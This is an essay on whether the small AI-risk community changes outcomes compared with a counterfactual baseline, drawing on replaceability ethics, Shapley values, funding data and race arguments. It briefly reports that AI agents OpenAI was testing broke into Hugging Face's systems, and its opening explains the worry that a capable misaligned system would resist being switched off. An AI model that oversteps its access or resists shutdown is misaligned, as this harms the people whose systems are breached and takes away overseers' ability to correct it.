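# Does a small group working on AI risk make a difference, compared with leaving the outcome to others?

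## What does it mean to ask whether a small group makes a difference?

Since about 2000, a small number of researchers, writers and donors have worried that advanced artificial intelligence could cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects). To try to lower that risk, they do research, lobby governments, give money and in some cases build AI themselves. Much larger companies and governments, which have other aims, also shape the technology. Asking whether the small group makes a difference means comparing the world in which it acts with one in which it stays out. Nobody can observe the second world, so people who agree on every fact about the first can still disagree about the answer.

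The worry starts from the way developers train AI systems on data instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, which means they cannot directly check what aims a system has acquired. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. If alignment failed in a system more capable than people at nearly every task, people might be unable to correct it or switch it off, because almost any goal gives a capable system some reason to keep itself running.

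According to Campos and Schiff in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, the field's pioneers also believed that alignment is an extremely difficult technical problem and that AI progress will at some point accelerate sharply. Many people who joined after 2015 hold milder versions of both beliefs. Others worry more about humans who might use AI to make biological weapons or attack infrastructure, and critics regard the extreme scenarios as speculative. But in 2023 the heads of the top AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Their companies are frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models of their time. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

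### Who the group is, and how small

Campos and Schiff define the group as the people and organisations that try to reduce extreme AI risks "through and with private philanthropy". One of its first organisations was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 to speed up the arrival of human-level AI. The institute turned to the dangers of AI in 2005. Large donors arrived from 2015 onwards.

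The group has no clear boundary. Dario Amodei led safety work at OpenAI before he left to start Anthropic, but if all of Anthropic counts, the group is no longer small. The usual counts are narrower, covering the people whose job is to reduce the risk, wherever they work, and the money donors give for that purpose.

About 1,100 people worked full time at organisations devoted to AI safety in 2025, some 600 of them on technical research and the rest on policy, advocacy and similar work. The numbers for many of these organisations are guesses, and the total leaves out academics who study AI safety but don't belong to any of them. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson (2026) counted roughly 373 people focused on safety among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%, in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. Her count doesn't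 use a firm definition of a safety job, and some of these people may work on everyday harms rather than catastrophe. Some people also appear in both counts, so the two can't simply be added.

Money is only slightly easier to track. The thirteen funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from an online grant platform, gave about $566 million in 2025 and were on course to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Both totals are rough, because several entries are estimates and some money that passes from one funder to another is counted twice. Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, accounts for about 70% of the 2025 total and more than half of the 2026 total. Its own *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) covers a somewhat different set of grants and reports $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and a projected $1 billion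 or more in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is the second-largest funder in Manifund's digest for 2026, at an expected $250 million. Some of the money for reducing AI risk therefore comes from the success of a company that the rest of the field wants to restrain.

All of this is tiny compared with what the industry spends. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720–740 billion, roughly 400 times the year's safety giving. Those four companies and Oracle together spent about $2.5 billion a day in their latest quarter (PYMNTS, *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*, 2026), more than a year of safety philanthropy. These comparisons overstate the gap, because capital spending pays for warehouses and offices as well as AI. A cleaner comparison uses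 Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, 2026), nearly five times what all the safety funders expected to give in the full year.

These ratios compare resources, so they don't measure the group's impact. A team of ten could matter more than a data centre if every developer adopted its method, and even a thousand people could matter very little if they repeated what the companies' own engineers are doing. The ratios do mean that the group couldn't get its way by outspending anyone.

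### Impact as a difference

The standard way to state the question is as a subtraction:

**counterfactual impact = V(the world in which the group acts) − V(the baseline)**

Here V is whatever measure of value one cares about, such as the chance that humanity avoids an existential catastrophe. The baseline is what would happen if the group did not act, including how everyone else would respond to its absence. Because others would act differently without the group, we can't measure its impact by removing everything it produced from the world as it is and leaving the rest unchanged.

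Campos and Schiff illustrate the point with two researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice receives a research grant. Her output doesn't measure the grant's impact, because without the grant the money might have gone to Bob, or Alice might have pursued a more or less promising direction. If ten other teams are already working on her problem, they might have found her results anyway.

A case from July 2026 has the same structure. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then brought in two outside organisations to investigate. One was Redwood Research, which had a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Redwood's chief scientist spent six days on OpenAI's premises alongside two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests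 AI models. Without the grant, there would still have been an investigation. The METR researchers would presumably still have come, and OpenAI might have found someone else to join them. The grant added whatever that replacement would have missed or been less willing to publish, which no record of the actual events contains.

Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do the group's work if the group didn't. It is only one part of how others would respond to the group's absence. If the group's researchers train newcomers, those newcomers may never enter the field without them, and the loss would then exceed the group's own output. The group's absence can also improve matters, if its talk of powerful AI draws people into building such systems. Only evidence about the people involved can show whether their response would make the outcome better or worse.

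### Three baselines that people confuse

Arguments about the group usually rely on one of three pictures of the world without it.

One possible comparison is with a world where nobody builds the technology. Critics who object that worried people are helping to create the thing they fear often have this world in mind. Sometimes they are making a forecast that the project would stall if all the careful people refused to work on it, and sometimes they are using it as a standard of blame. Only the forecast is a baseline in the sense defined above, because whether someone shares responsibility for a harm is a separate question from whether the harm would have happened without them.

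Another possible comparison is with a world where the group is absent and the remaining companies, investors and governments build AI anyway, perhaps a little later and perhaps with less care. People who defend working inside the AI industry nearly always use this comparison.

The third picture concerns what the group's members would otherwise do with their time and money. They might study alignment at a university, campaign for regulation or fund malaria nets. This is the opportunity cost. The other two pictures, that nobody builds and that others build, are rival claims about how the rest of the world behaves. A complete baseline combines one of them with the opportunity cost, because "the group does not act" doesn't specify what its members do instead.

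The same action can count as raising or lowering risk depending on the baseline, as an invented case shows. Suppose people worried about AI risk start an AI company, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI is then 10%. If nobody would otherwise have built advanced AI, the chance without the company would have been 0%, so starting it added ten percentage points of risk. If others would have built advanced AI anyway, and less carefully, the chance would have been, say, 15%, so starting the company removed five points.

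The founders' alternatives can reverse the verdict again. Grant that others would have built the technology, but suppose that the same people, had they worked on regulation, would have brought the chance down to 8%. The company is then five points better than idleness and two points worse than the founders' best alternative. (The chance of catastrophe is also a narrow measure. In a world where nobody builds advanced AI, people also go without whatever medicine and wealth it would have brought, and a fuller V would count that.)

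The best-known such dispute concerns Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Critics, as Campos and Schiff report them, hold that the money contributed substantially to OpenAI's success, and so sped up AI progress and raised the risk. Defenders reply that without the grant OpenAI would not have failed, but would have raised funds slightly earlier or from someone else. On their view, the grant changed little about the pace of AI, but may have given the foundation a say in how OpenAI handled safety. This defence depends on two claims: that other donors would have replaced the money, and that they would not have replaced the influence that came with it. Both could be true, but each needs its own evidence, and OpenAI's later success is not evidence for either.

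### Sooner, or at all

Even with the baseline fixed, "making a difference" can mean two distinct things. The group may cause something that would otherwise never have happened, or it may make something happen earlier than it would have (a speed-up effect).

Suppose the group completes 100 units of safety research this year. Without the group, others would have done 70 of those units two years later and never done the remaining 30. For the first two years, the world has 100 more units of research than it would have had without the group. After that, the difference is permanently 30 units, because others would have done the other 70 by then.

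One way to weigh the parts is to multiply the size of the lead by how long it lasts. The speed-up is worth a fixed 70 × 2 = 140 unit-years. The lasting part adds 30 unit-years each year, so it overtakes the speed-up after about four years and eight months and reaches 300 after ten years. By this measure, the 30% that nobody else would have done matters more in the long run than the 70% that somebody else would have done.

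That calculation assumes that research yields its benefit steadily, but protection against a catastrophe may not work that way. Suppose what matters is how much of the research exists when someone first switches on a dangerous system. The group's contribution then depends on when that happens. If it happens one year from now, the group contributes the full 100 units, because the others' 70 would have come too late. If it happens ten years from now, the group contributes 30, and the speed-up gave no extra protection against that danger. So the claim that the group "only" brought research forward is not an objection until someone specifies what purpose the earlier arrival served. Speed-ups can also do harm, which is what critics of the OpenAI grant allege.

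### The whole group and the next person

A donor or a student who wonders whether to join faces a smaller comparison, between the group with and without one more person or dollar. The difference that addition makes is the marginal effect. It can be very different from the average effect, which is the difference the whole group makes divided by its size.

If 1,000 people together lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, the average is a thousandth of a point each. But if the first 100 took the most promising problems and account for nine-tenths of the reduction, each of the other 900 adds only about a ninth of the average. A person can also add far more than the average, for example by being the one specialist a nearly complete team needs before it can do anything.

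Which case describes AI safety is partly an empirical question, and most of the testimony comes from interested parties. Coefficient Giving writes that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own growth is limited mainly by staff time. If so, one more capable person may make a large difference, but the foundation was also recruiting in the same post. Funding is growing quickly. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to this work, slightly more than in all of 2025, so a donor's thousand dollars now joins a much larger pool than it would have two years ago. The Next Web reports that the foundation's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy of all kinds if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. If a twentieth of that went to AI safety, it would more than double the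 field's 2026 budget.

None of this is direct evidence about what the group as a whole has achieved. A field can have made a large difference and still have little use for another recruit. Similarly, showing that the next thousand dollars would change nothing does not show that the first hundred million changed nothing.

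## If someone else would do it anyway, does it matter who does it?

In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemical weapons factory offering a job to George, a chemist who objects to such weapons. If George declines, a keener colleague will take the job and push the work much further than George would. George should accept if only the outcome matters. Williams thought George still had a strong ethical reason to refuse, because the work would go against his deepest moral commitments. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), William MacAskill grants that Williams was right about George but argues that many real careers are unlike his.

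Two years after Williams, Jonathan Glover's "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" examined the general excuse (Glover, 2003, Polish translation). Like Williams, Glover describes a scientist who works on chemical weapons. The scientist admits that the world would be better off without the research but says, truthfully, that someone else would do it if he didn't. People who build AI that they consider dangerous often say much the same. But this excuse would cover almost anything. Even a hired killer could use it, since somebody else is always willing to take the job. Most of us wouldn't accept it from the killer, but a consequentialist, who judges acts only by their consequences, has to explain what is wrong with it.

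### Too small to notice

People sometimes say that an act makes no difference when they mean that it makes a small one. Glover thinks the difference often seems small only because the problem is so large. A donation that saves one person from starving leaves the famine almost as large as before, yet in any other setting we would think saving a life was very important.

In other cases the effect is tiny. Someone who leaves a heater on during a power shortage might lengthen the blackout by a hundredth of a second for everybody. Glover uses a story about bandits to show why such effects can't count as zero. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's bowl, which holds 100 beans. A week later they come back with moral doubts, so each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl instead. The villagers lose all 10,000 beans,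 as before, but no bandit has taken more than one bean from any villager, which is too little to notice. If unnoticeable harms counted as zero, no bandit would have done any harm, even though the village went hungry.

Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, we should count each act as causing a fraction of the harm it contributes to. If a hundred acts like mine make a noticeable difference, I am responsible for a hundredth of it. But the size of the harm doesn't settle whether the act is wrong. The lecture notes *Making No Difference* (Pomona College, 2019) describe a student's objection in class that everyone in Los Angeles adds to the smog but hardly anyone adds enough to be doing wrong. She had a point, since a very small harm can be smaller than the burden of avoiding it.

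Votes work differently. If one candidate has 1,000 votes, a rival with 999 loses completely, and an extra vote that leaves the winner unchanged doesn't achieve a fraction of a victory. Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that acts of this kind can still matter, because people seldom know where the threshold lies. His example is a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing. But a shopper who knows nothing about the day's sales has a 1 in 25 chance that the total will be an exact multiple of 25, in which case staying away would have spared 25 chickens. The expected effect of buying one is therefore

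**1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken,**

just as if the butcher ordered birds one at a time. The size of the crate makes no difference, because a larger crate lowers the chance of tipping the order and raises the stakes by the same factor.

Glover calls the chance that one vote decides a general election ridiculously small and looks for other reasons to vote. Kagan's method would multiply that chance by what is at stake. If a voter has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the result, and the better government is worth $10 billion to the country, the vote has an expected value of $1,000.

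Kagan's result depends on the shopper's ignorance, as he says. If she knows that exactly 66 other people will each buy a chicken today, she knows the butcher will order two crates whether or not she buys one. The exception also covers partial knowledge, which people usually have. Suppose she knows only that the day's total, including her own purchase, will fall between 60 and 70. No multiple of 25 lies in that range, so her purchase has no effect. If the total will fall between 70 and 80, with each number equally likely, she has a 1 in 11 chance of making the butcher order another crate of 25, so her expected effect is about 2.3 chickens. The same reasoning applies to a small group lobbying for a law. It should expect much less than an average effect if the bill is fifty votes short, and much more if it is one vote short.

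Kagan also has an answer to the bandit case that doesn't divide the harm into shares. He imagines a torture machine with 1,000 switches, each of which supposedly raises the current too little for the victim to feel. The victim says he is not in pain when every switch is off, and says he is when every switch is on. If no single switch changed his answer, he would still say he was not in pain with all of them on. So at least one switch makes a difference he can feel, and anyone who flips a switch risks flipping that one. Likewise, a villager whose bowl empties one bean at a time must notice the loss at some point.

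### When a replacement is waiting

Neither argument applies to George. His colleague is certain to take the job if George refuses, so George has no chance of deciding the result.

Glover replies that even if someone else would do the job, turning it down has other effects. A scientist who declines a weapons job can look for socially useful research, which the other candidates might not have done. His refusal may make weapons work slightly less respectable among his colleagues, and it lets him campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. If he instead took the job and secretly worked slowly, he would have to lie all day at work and might find it hard to stop lying elsewhere.

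Some side effects also reinforce themselves, in what Glover calls spirals. When a small party gains votes, it looks more likely to win and so attracts more votes. When people sell a currency, others lose confidence in it and sell too. One refusal could similarly make the next refusal easier. But we rarely know where a spiral begins or how fast it will grow, so the possibility of one is a reason to look for evidence, not to assume it will happen. Glover concedes that, even counting side effects, an obscure scientist with a large family, no influence and no other prospects may have no good consequentialist reason to turn the job down. If so, Glover thinks we should accept the conclusion.

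### Chains of replacements

The same reasoning applies to useful jobs, where it reduces the credit a person can claim. In *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014), 80,000 Hours called replaceability a core concept in career choice among effective altruists, people who try to find the most effective ways of doing good. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, wrote his thesis on the subject, *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (Todd, 2012). It begins with what he calls the simple analysis, which compares a person's work in a job with what their replacement would have done. In MacAskill's version, a charity worker called Sophie saves ten lives a week. Her replacement would have saved nine, so Sophie's impact is one life a week.

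The simple analysis leaves out where the replacement comes from. If he already has a job, he leaves a gap there, someone else fills it, and that person leaves another gap. Todd calls this the iteration effect, and his "sophisticated analysis" adds up the effects at every step. Suppose that Sophie's replacement, Ben, works at another charity. Carla would fill Ben's post, and Dan, who has no job, would fill Carla's. These are the lives saved each week, in invented numbers:

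| Post | If Sophie takes the job | If Sophie stays out |
|---|---|---|
| The job Sophie considers | Sophie: 10 | Ben: 9 |
| Ben's present job | Ben: 6 | Carla: 4 |
| Carla's present job | Carla: 3 | Dan: 2 |
| Total | 19 | 15 |

Sophie's impact is four lives a week, which is less than the ten she saves in person but more than the one calculated in the simple analysis. The simple analysis leaves out the useful work Ben was already doing, which Sophie's arrival lets him continue. In a small field such as AI safety, a replacement often comes from another post in the same field, so the simple analysis will tend to understate what a good recruit adds.

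Because of this chain of replacements, Sophie can also do net harm by taking the job. Suppose Ben now has a job that causes two deaths a week and that nobody would fill if he left. If Sophie declines the charity post, Ben takes it and saves nine lives a week. If she accepts, she saves ten, but Ben's job still causes two deaths, for a net total of eight, which is one life a week fewer than if she had declined.

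The calculation should also include what Sophie would do if she didn't take the first post. She might save five lives a week in a different job, displacing someone who would have saved three and who then has no work. That alternative would save two more lives a week than if she did nothing, so, using the numbers in the table, the advantage of taking the first post would fall from four lives to two.

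All of this assumes that somebody fills the vacancy. Todd (2015), in *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)*, wrote that when someone turns down a skilled job, the employer often finds no suitable substitute and leaves it empty. This was one reason 80,000 Hours had come to give replaceability less weight. If there is an even chance that Sophie's post would stay empty, the expected output without her is 4.5 lives, and even the simple analysis gives her an impact of 5.5. The chance that a post stays empty also makes refusing a harmful job more effective. If there is one chance in twenty that the weapons factory finds nobody but George, his refusal prevents, in expectation, a twentieth of the damage he would have done there. He must subtract from this the extra damage that a keener colleague would do the other nineteen times.

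MacAskill uses replaceability mainly to argue for earning money and giving it away. Suppose Sophie takes a well-paid job instead of a charity post. Someone else will do the charity work, but if she had turned down the well-paid job, the person who took it would probably have given away very little. MacAskill guesses that a typical graduate could fund two workers at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined, and that half of the good she would have done as a charity worker would happen anyway. These guesses make donating 40 times better than doing the charity work herself (2 × 10 ÷ ½). Replaceability contributes only a factor of two, while the assumption that donors can pick much better charities than they could work for contributes a factor of ten.

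MacAskill then extends the argument to jobs that do harm. Suppose Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company because it pays best. If she declined, someone else would take the job and probably cause at least as much carbon dioxide to be emitted, so nobody is worse off because of her, and the people who benefit from her donations are better off. MacAskill doesn't defend contract killing or similar work on these grounds. The argument works only if Sophie does no more harm than her replacement would, and the iteration effect makes that harder to show. If the engineer she displaces moves to another oil company, the industry has one more engineer than it would have had without her. MacAskill notes that replacement can be more complicated than his example but thinks the complications don't affect the basic philosophical point. They do affect whether his condition is met in a given industry.

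His historical example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis. Schindler deliberately ran them less efficiently than a replacement would have, and used the money to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews. His case shows that working for an immoral organisation is not always wrong. But we know about him because he succeeded, so we can learn little from his case about how often people who try this succeed.

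### Dividing the credit

Newton and Leibniz invented calculus at roughly the same time. If either had never lived, the other would still have invented it, so the counterfactual impact of each is zero. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) argues that such cases call for a different measure, the Shapley value, which divides the credit for a joint result among the parties. Each party's share is the average of what it adds when it joins, taken over every order in which the parties could join one at a time.

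Suppose two groups, A and B, are working toward a result worth 1. In one case, either group could produce the result alone, as Newton and Leibniz each did with calculus. In the other, both groups are needed, as when two donors each hold half the money for a project that is useless until fully funded.

| | Either is enough: A adds | Either is enough: B adds | Both needed: A adds | Both needed: B adds |
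|---|---|---|---|---|
| A joins first | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B joins first | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value (the average) | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Counterfactual impact | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The counterfactual impacts add up to 0 in the first case and 2 in the second, even though the result is worth 1 in both. Shapley values always add up to the value of the result, so two charities can't each claim full credit for saving the same life.

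Shapley values need not divide credit equally. If an organisation creates a post worth 100 and three equally good applicants would otherwise be idle, the organisation's Shapley value is 75 and each applicant's is about 8.3. With seven applicants, the values are 87.5 and about 1.8. (Sempere's figures for seven, 85.7 and 2.4, are the values for six.) Each applicant's counterfactual impact is zero in all these cases.

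Counterfactual impact is what would change if a group dropped out and everyone else responded. The Shapley value divides a result fairly among the parties who produced it. Sempere wants to use the Shapley value for decisions as well, and in one of his examples it seems to work better than counterfactual impact. Twenty people can either join a project worth 100 that needs all of them, or each do something worth 10 alone. Each person's counterfactual impact in the joint project is 100, so if everyone maximises their own counterfactual impact, they produce 100 in total instead of 200. The Shapley value of joining is only 5 per person, less than the 10 from working alone, so it correctly favours working separately.

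Critics reply that this is bad advice once the others have made up their minds. If nineteen people have committed to the joint project, a twentieth who leaves to earn her 10 destroys 100. Counting shares can also lead people to stay where they aren't needed. Kagan, borrowing from Derek Parfit, imagines five people who together save 25 lives when four would have been enough. Equal division credits each rescuer with five lives, as does the Shapley value, since the five are interchangeable. One of them might therefore stay rather than leave to save somebody else, because five lives are more than one. But if she left, the other four would still save all 25, and she would save one more.

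Defenders of Shapley values answer that the calculation should take fixed choices as given and divide credit only among people who can still choose. They add that large donors deal with each other year after year, so fewer choices are fixed than a donor may think. This corrects the advice, but by bringing back the counterfactual question, because when only one person still has a choice, her Shapley value equals her counterfactual impact. And if all twenty people can still choose together, they can compare 200 with 100 directly, without dividing credit. Shapley values are useful for sharing out rewards afterwards, but they can't show that a small group changed the outcome, since a party can get half the credit for something that would have happened without it.

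### Clean hands

Williams's own objection was that this counting leaves out George's integrity. Glover connects it with Solzhenitsyn's Nobel speech, which said that a brave man may be unable to keep the lie out of the world but can refuse to take part in it. Glover replies that refusing to take part may harm other people. In another of Williams's cases, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, and a visitor called Jim can save nineteen of them by shooting one himself. If he refuses, all twenty will die. Even Williams thought that Jim should probably shoot, as MacAskill points out, but Williams objected that utilitarians make the choice look easy.

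Friedrich Engels hated working for a capitalist firm but stayed to pay for Marx's research, and MacAskill thinks this showed more integrity than quitting would have. That may be true, but Engels's salary paid for the cause he believed in, whereas George would only be making weapons less enthusiastically than someone else would. In any case, integrity is a reason to refuse despite the consequences, so one can accept it completely and still agree that the factory would produce fewer weapons if George worked there.

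Many people would hold George partly to blame for what the weapons did, even if his colleague would have made more of them. Shapley values fit this judgement better than counterfactual impact does. Sempere imagines ten people who each release a copy of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, when one release is enough to cause the full 10 million units of damage. Each person's counterfactual damage is zero, but Shapley values assign each of them 1 million units. That may be the right way to assign blame, but it gives no reason to think that any one of them could have prevented the damage by holding back.

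The excuse is also convenient for people who want the job anyway. According to a post on the Uehiro Centre's ethics blog at Oxford, people who earn money in a harmful industry and give it away can feel wholly responsible for the good they do, while responsibility for the harm feels shared and lighter. Anyone who would enjoy the salary also has a motive to overestimate the chance that someone else would fill the post, and small errors in that estimate can change the conclusion. Suppose a job does harm worth 10 and the salary pays for donations worth 3. If someone equally harmful would certainly fill the post otherwise, taking it does 3 units of good. If there is a 30% chance that the post would stay empty, taking it also adds 3 units of expected harm, which cancels the benefit.

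MacAskill admits that people who take high-paying jobs in order to donate may burn out, or adopt their colleagues' values and keep the money. To guard against this, he suggests public pledges or a legally binding promise to give. He says such failures come from weakness of will and so don't show that charity work is the more ethical career. But an estimate of impact has to include these failures whatever their cause.

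### If everyone reasoned this way

Each candidate for George's job can truthfully say that someone else would take it, but only because the others are willing. Suppose ten chemists are qualified, and each has a 50% chance of refusing, independently of the rest. If George refuses, the post stays empty only if the other nine also refuse, and the chance of that is (½)⁹, or 1 in 512. If each of the others has a 90% chance of refusing, the chance rises to 0.9⁹, or about 39%. How replaceable George is therefore depends on what other chemists find acceptable. A refusal that changes nothing today could still matter if it makes later refusals more likely, which is the kind of spiral Glover described.

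Glover, following the philosopher David Lyons, argues that George can't decide whether to work on chemical weapons by asking what would happen if everyone did the same, because the answer depends on how we describe what he is doing. If every scientist did this work, the result would be terrible. But George proposes to work on such weapons only where an equally capable person would otherwise do so, and if everyone followed that policy, the outcome would be about the same as if they had refused. We can get a different answer by ignoring what other people will do, but that can be disastrous. A country might disarm because the world would be better if all countries did, and then find that it is the only one without weapons.

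MacAskill accepts that his career advice would fail if everyone took it, since someone has to do the charity work that donors pay for. The advice is for a world where few people give much away, and it would have to change as more people followed it.

Glover's stranger conclusion is that if "someone else would do it" is occasionally a good argument but most people would abuse it, those who accept it should sometimes keep quiet about it. He puts this at the end of his paper, in imitation of the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who buried a similar thought on page 490 of his main book. An organisation that has to justify its work to employees, donors and the public can hardly keep the argument secret. If it announces that others would do the work anyway, it may also weaken the reluctance that would have stopped some of them.

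## What would happen to AI if the worried group did nothing?

Nobody can be sure what would happen to AI if the worried group stopped work tomorrow, because that depends on how companies, customers, generals and voters would behave without the group. Williams avoided this uncertainty in George's case by stipulating that a keener colleague would take the job. Many people in Washington and in the industry think someone will build very powerful AI in any case, perhaps with less care. Some researchers think ordinary commercial and scientific incentives would deal with most of the danger. Others think people could slow the technology down or refuse it. These forecasts all start from today, so they include whatever the group has already changed.

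### "Someone will build it anyway"

In American politics, this forecast usually takes the form of a race with China. *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects examples. The White House titled its AI plan "Winning the Race". Vice President Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI, and senators from both parties, Ted Cruz and Chuck Schumer, have said that the country must not fall behind. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". His remark is some evidence that the people who would build AI without the worried group would be less careful.

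In *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, Nate Sharpe (2025) rejects this forecast but lists the pressures behind it. Companies that fall behind go out of business, investors see trillions of dollars to be made, each military fears coming second, and many engineers find the problem irresistible. Most of these pressures would remain if the group did nothing.

People who hold this view can also point to how quickly competitors copy each other. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, and kept quiet about its methods. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same kind. Arbel and Tokson argue that nobody outside OpenAI had known whether the approach would work on a large scale, and that competitors redirected their efforts towards it once o1 showed that it did. We therefore can't infer from the four-month gap how long DeepSeek would have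 taken if OpenAI had held back.

The claim that the outcome is inevitable also rests partly on the behaviour of people who believe it. Each company justifies building AI by pointing to its rivals, which do the same. Arbel and Tokson call the race a "hyperstition", a belief that becomes true because people act on it. When one government spends more on AI, its rival sees a threat and spends more too, which gives both fresh evidence of a race. This spending doesn't show that companies and governments would do the same if they stopped believing in the race, so it can't establish that the outcome is inevitable. But the belief can still be a good guide to what would happen if the worried group went silent, because most politicians and executives would presumably go on believing in the race, and the building would continue.

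Scott Alexander argues in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that countries usually gain little by developing a technology first. Edison got rich from electricity, but America gained no special advantage, and every developed country has electricity today. Alexander says much the same about cars and computers. Nuclear weapons were different, because a country either had them or didn't. AI would resemble them only if a system began improving itself so quickly that a lead of a few months became decisive. But then its developers would have no time to correct its faults between versions, and winning would be about as dangerous as losing. So people can't consistently say both that AI is too ordinary to need much caution and that a country would lose everything by pausing.

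Alexander doubted that AI would improve itself so fast, but the possibility now looks less remote. Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and joined the board of its nonprofit parent in September 2026. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026) reports OpenAI's prediction that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. His own estimate ranges from several months to several years. Arbel and Tokson expect shortages of hardware and electricity to limit AI's self-improvement, so that competitors would soon catch up.

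The forecast would look wrong if a leading developer slowed down and its followers also slowed down because they had nobody to copy. It would also look wrong if several companies could build a profitable kind of AI but none did for years.

### Refusing a valuable technology

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, answers the claim of inevitability by listing valuable technologies that people have held back over safety or ethical concerns, including nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. According to Grace, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Progress can be slow even when nobody objects. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to develop a drug from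 it until 1939. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think.

She also suspects that people treat temporary delays as worthless. A few extra years could be enough for safety research to be ready in time, so "someone will build it eventually" is a weak reason not to slow AI down.

Still, a list of successes can't tell us how often restraint works. One would also need to count the technologies that people tried to hold back and couldn't. Sharpe describes five cases of restraint and is frank about their limits:

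| Case | What people gave up | Why it is a limited guide to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere | Testing moved underground and the arms race continued |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Weapons of mass destruction in orbit | Rivals can detect nuclear-armed satellites fairly easily |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1975 | Developing and stockpiling biological weapons | There was no commercial market, other weapons worked better, and some countries cheated |
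| Asilomar conference, 1975 | Certain experiments with recombinant DNA | The scientists wanted guidelines so that the field could go on |
| Human cloning, after Dolly the sheep | Cloning people | Nearly everyone found it repugnant, and results would have taken many years |

Sharpe adds that the economic and military incentives to build AI may be far larger, and that inspectors would find it harder to check compliance because developers use the same chips and methods for harmless and dangerous systems. He would rather build agreement now on the warning signs that would justify a pause than pause immediately, which he considers infeasible and not quite warranted yet.

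Restraint may not need a treaty. Grace points out that the whole world coordinates on not eating sand because hardly anyone wants to. If powerful AI meant near-certain death for its makers, spreading accurate information might be enough to stop them. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who chairs the International AI Safety Report, also thinks coordination can be informal. Before the February 2026 AI summit in India, Transformer reported in its piece *Yoshua Bengio* that he expected no treaty from the summit but thought such meetings helped.

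The comparison with sand works only if the people who make the decisions already think AI is about that dangerous, and few do. In the survey Grace cites, the median machine learning researcher gave a 5–10% chance that AI would cause human extinction. Someone who expects a 5% chance of disaster and a 95% chance of a fortune faces a different choice from someone offered a plate of sand. Grace accepts this, and her essay also models races in which the danger is less than certain. Sharpe quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying in 2023 that the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe might be 10–25%, and his company has continued to build AI. That counts against the idea that people will stop once they recognise a serious risk, but they might still stop if they were nearly certain of disaster.

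People could refuse AI, but they might not do so without the group. The group could make an enormous difference if the public would refuse only after the group had persuaded it, but its campaigning is replaceable if voters and officials would refuse without any prompting. Grace gives evidence for both possibilities. She doesn't remember ever having trouble discussing the danger with strangers, and some of them were fairly worried too, including a make-up artist and a driver in Santiago. But several of her practical suggestions depend on somebody persuading or organising others, and she was writing because people in her circle had mostly dismissed the idea of slowing AI down. Refusal without the group would look much less likely if most of the public accepted that the danger was real and no government acted.

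### Would ordinary incentives be enough?

The commercial argument is that customers will pay for systems that work and don't harm them. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) makes this argument about computer security. If AI makes programming almost free, companies will no longer have to choose between adding features and fixing bugs, and even a small business could have AI agents guarding its network day and night. On this view, AI will probably help defenders more than attackers.

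The scientific argument is that researchers will fix dangerous faults as they find them. In 2019 the research group AI Impacts interviewed four people who were fairly optimistic about this: Christiano, the economist Robin Hanson, Adam Gleave, who now runs the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, and Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley.

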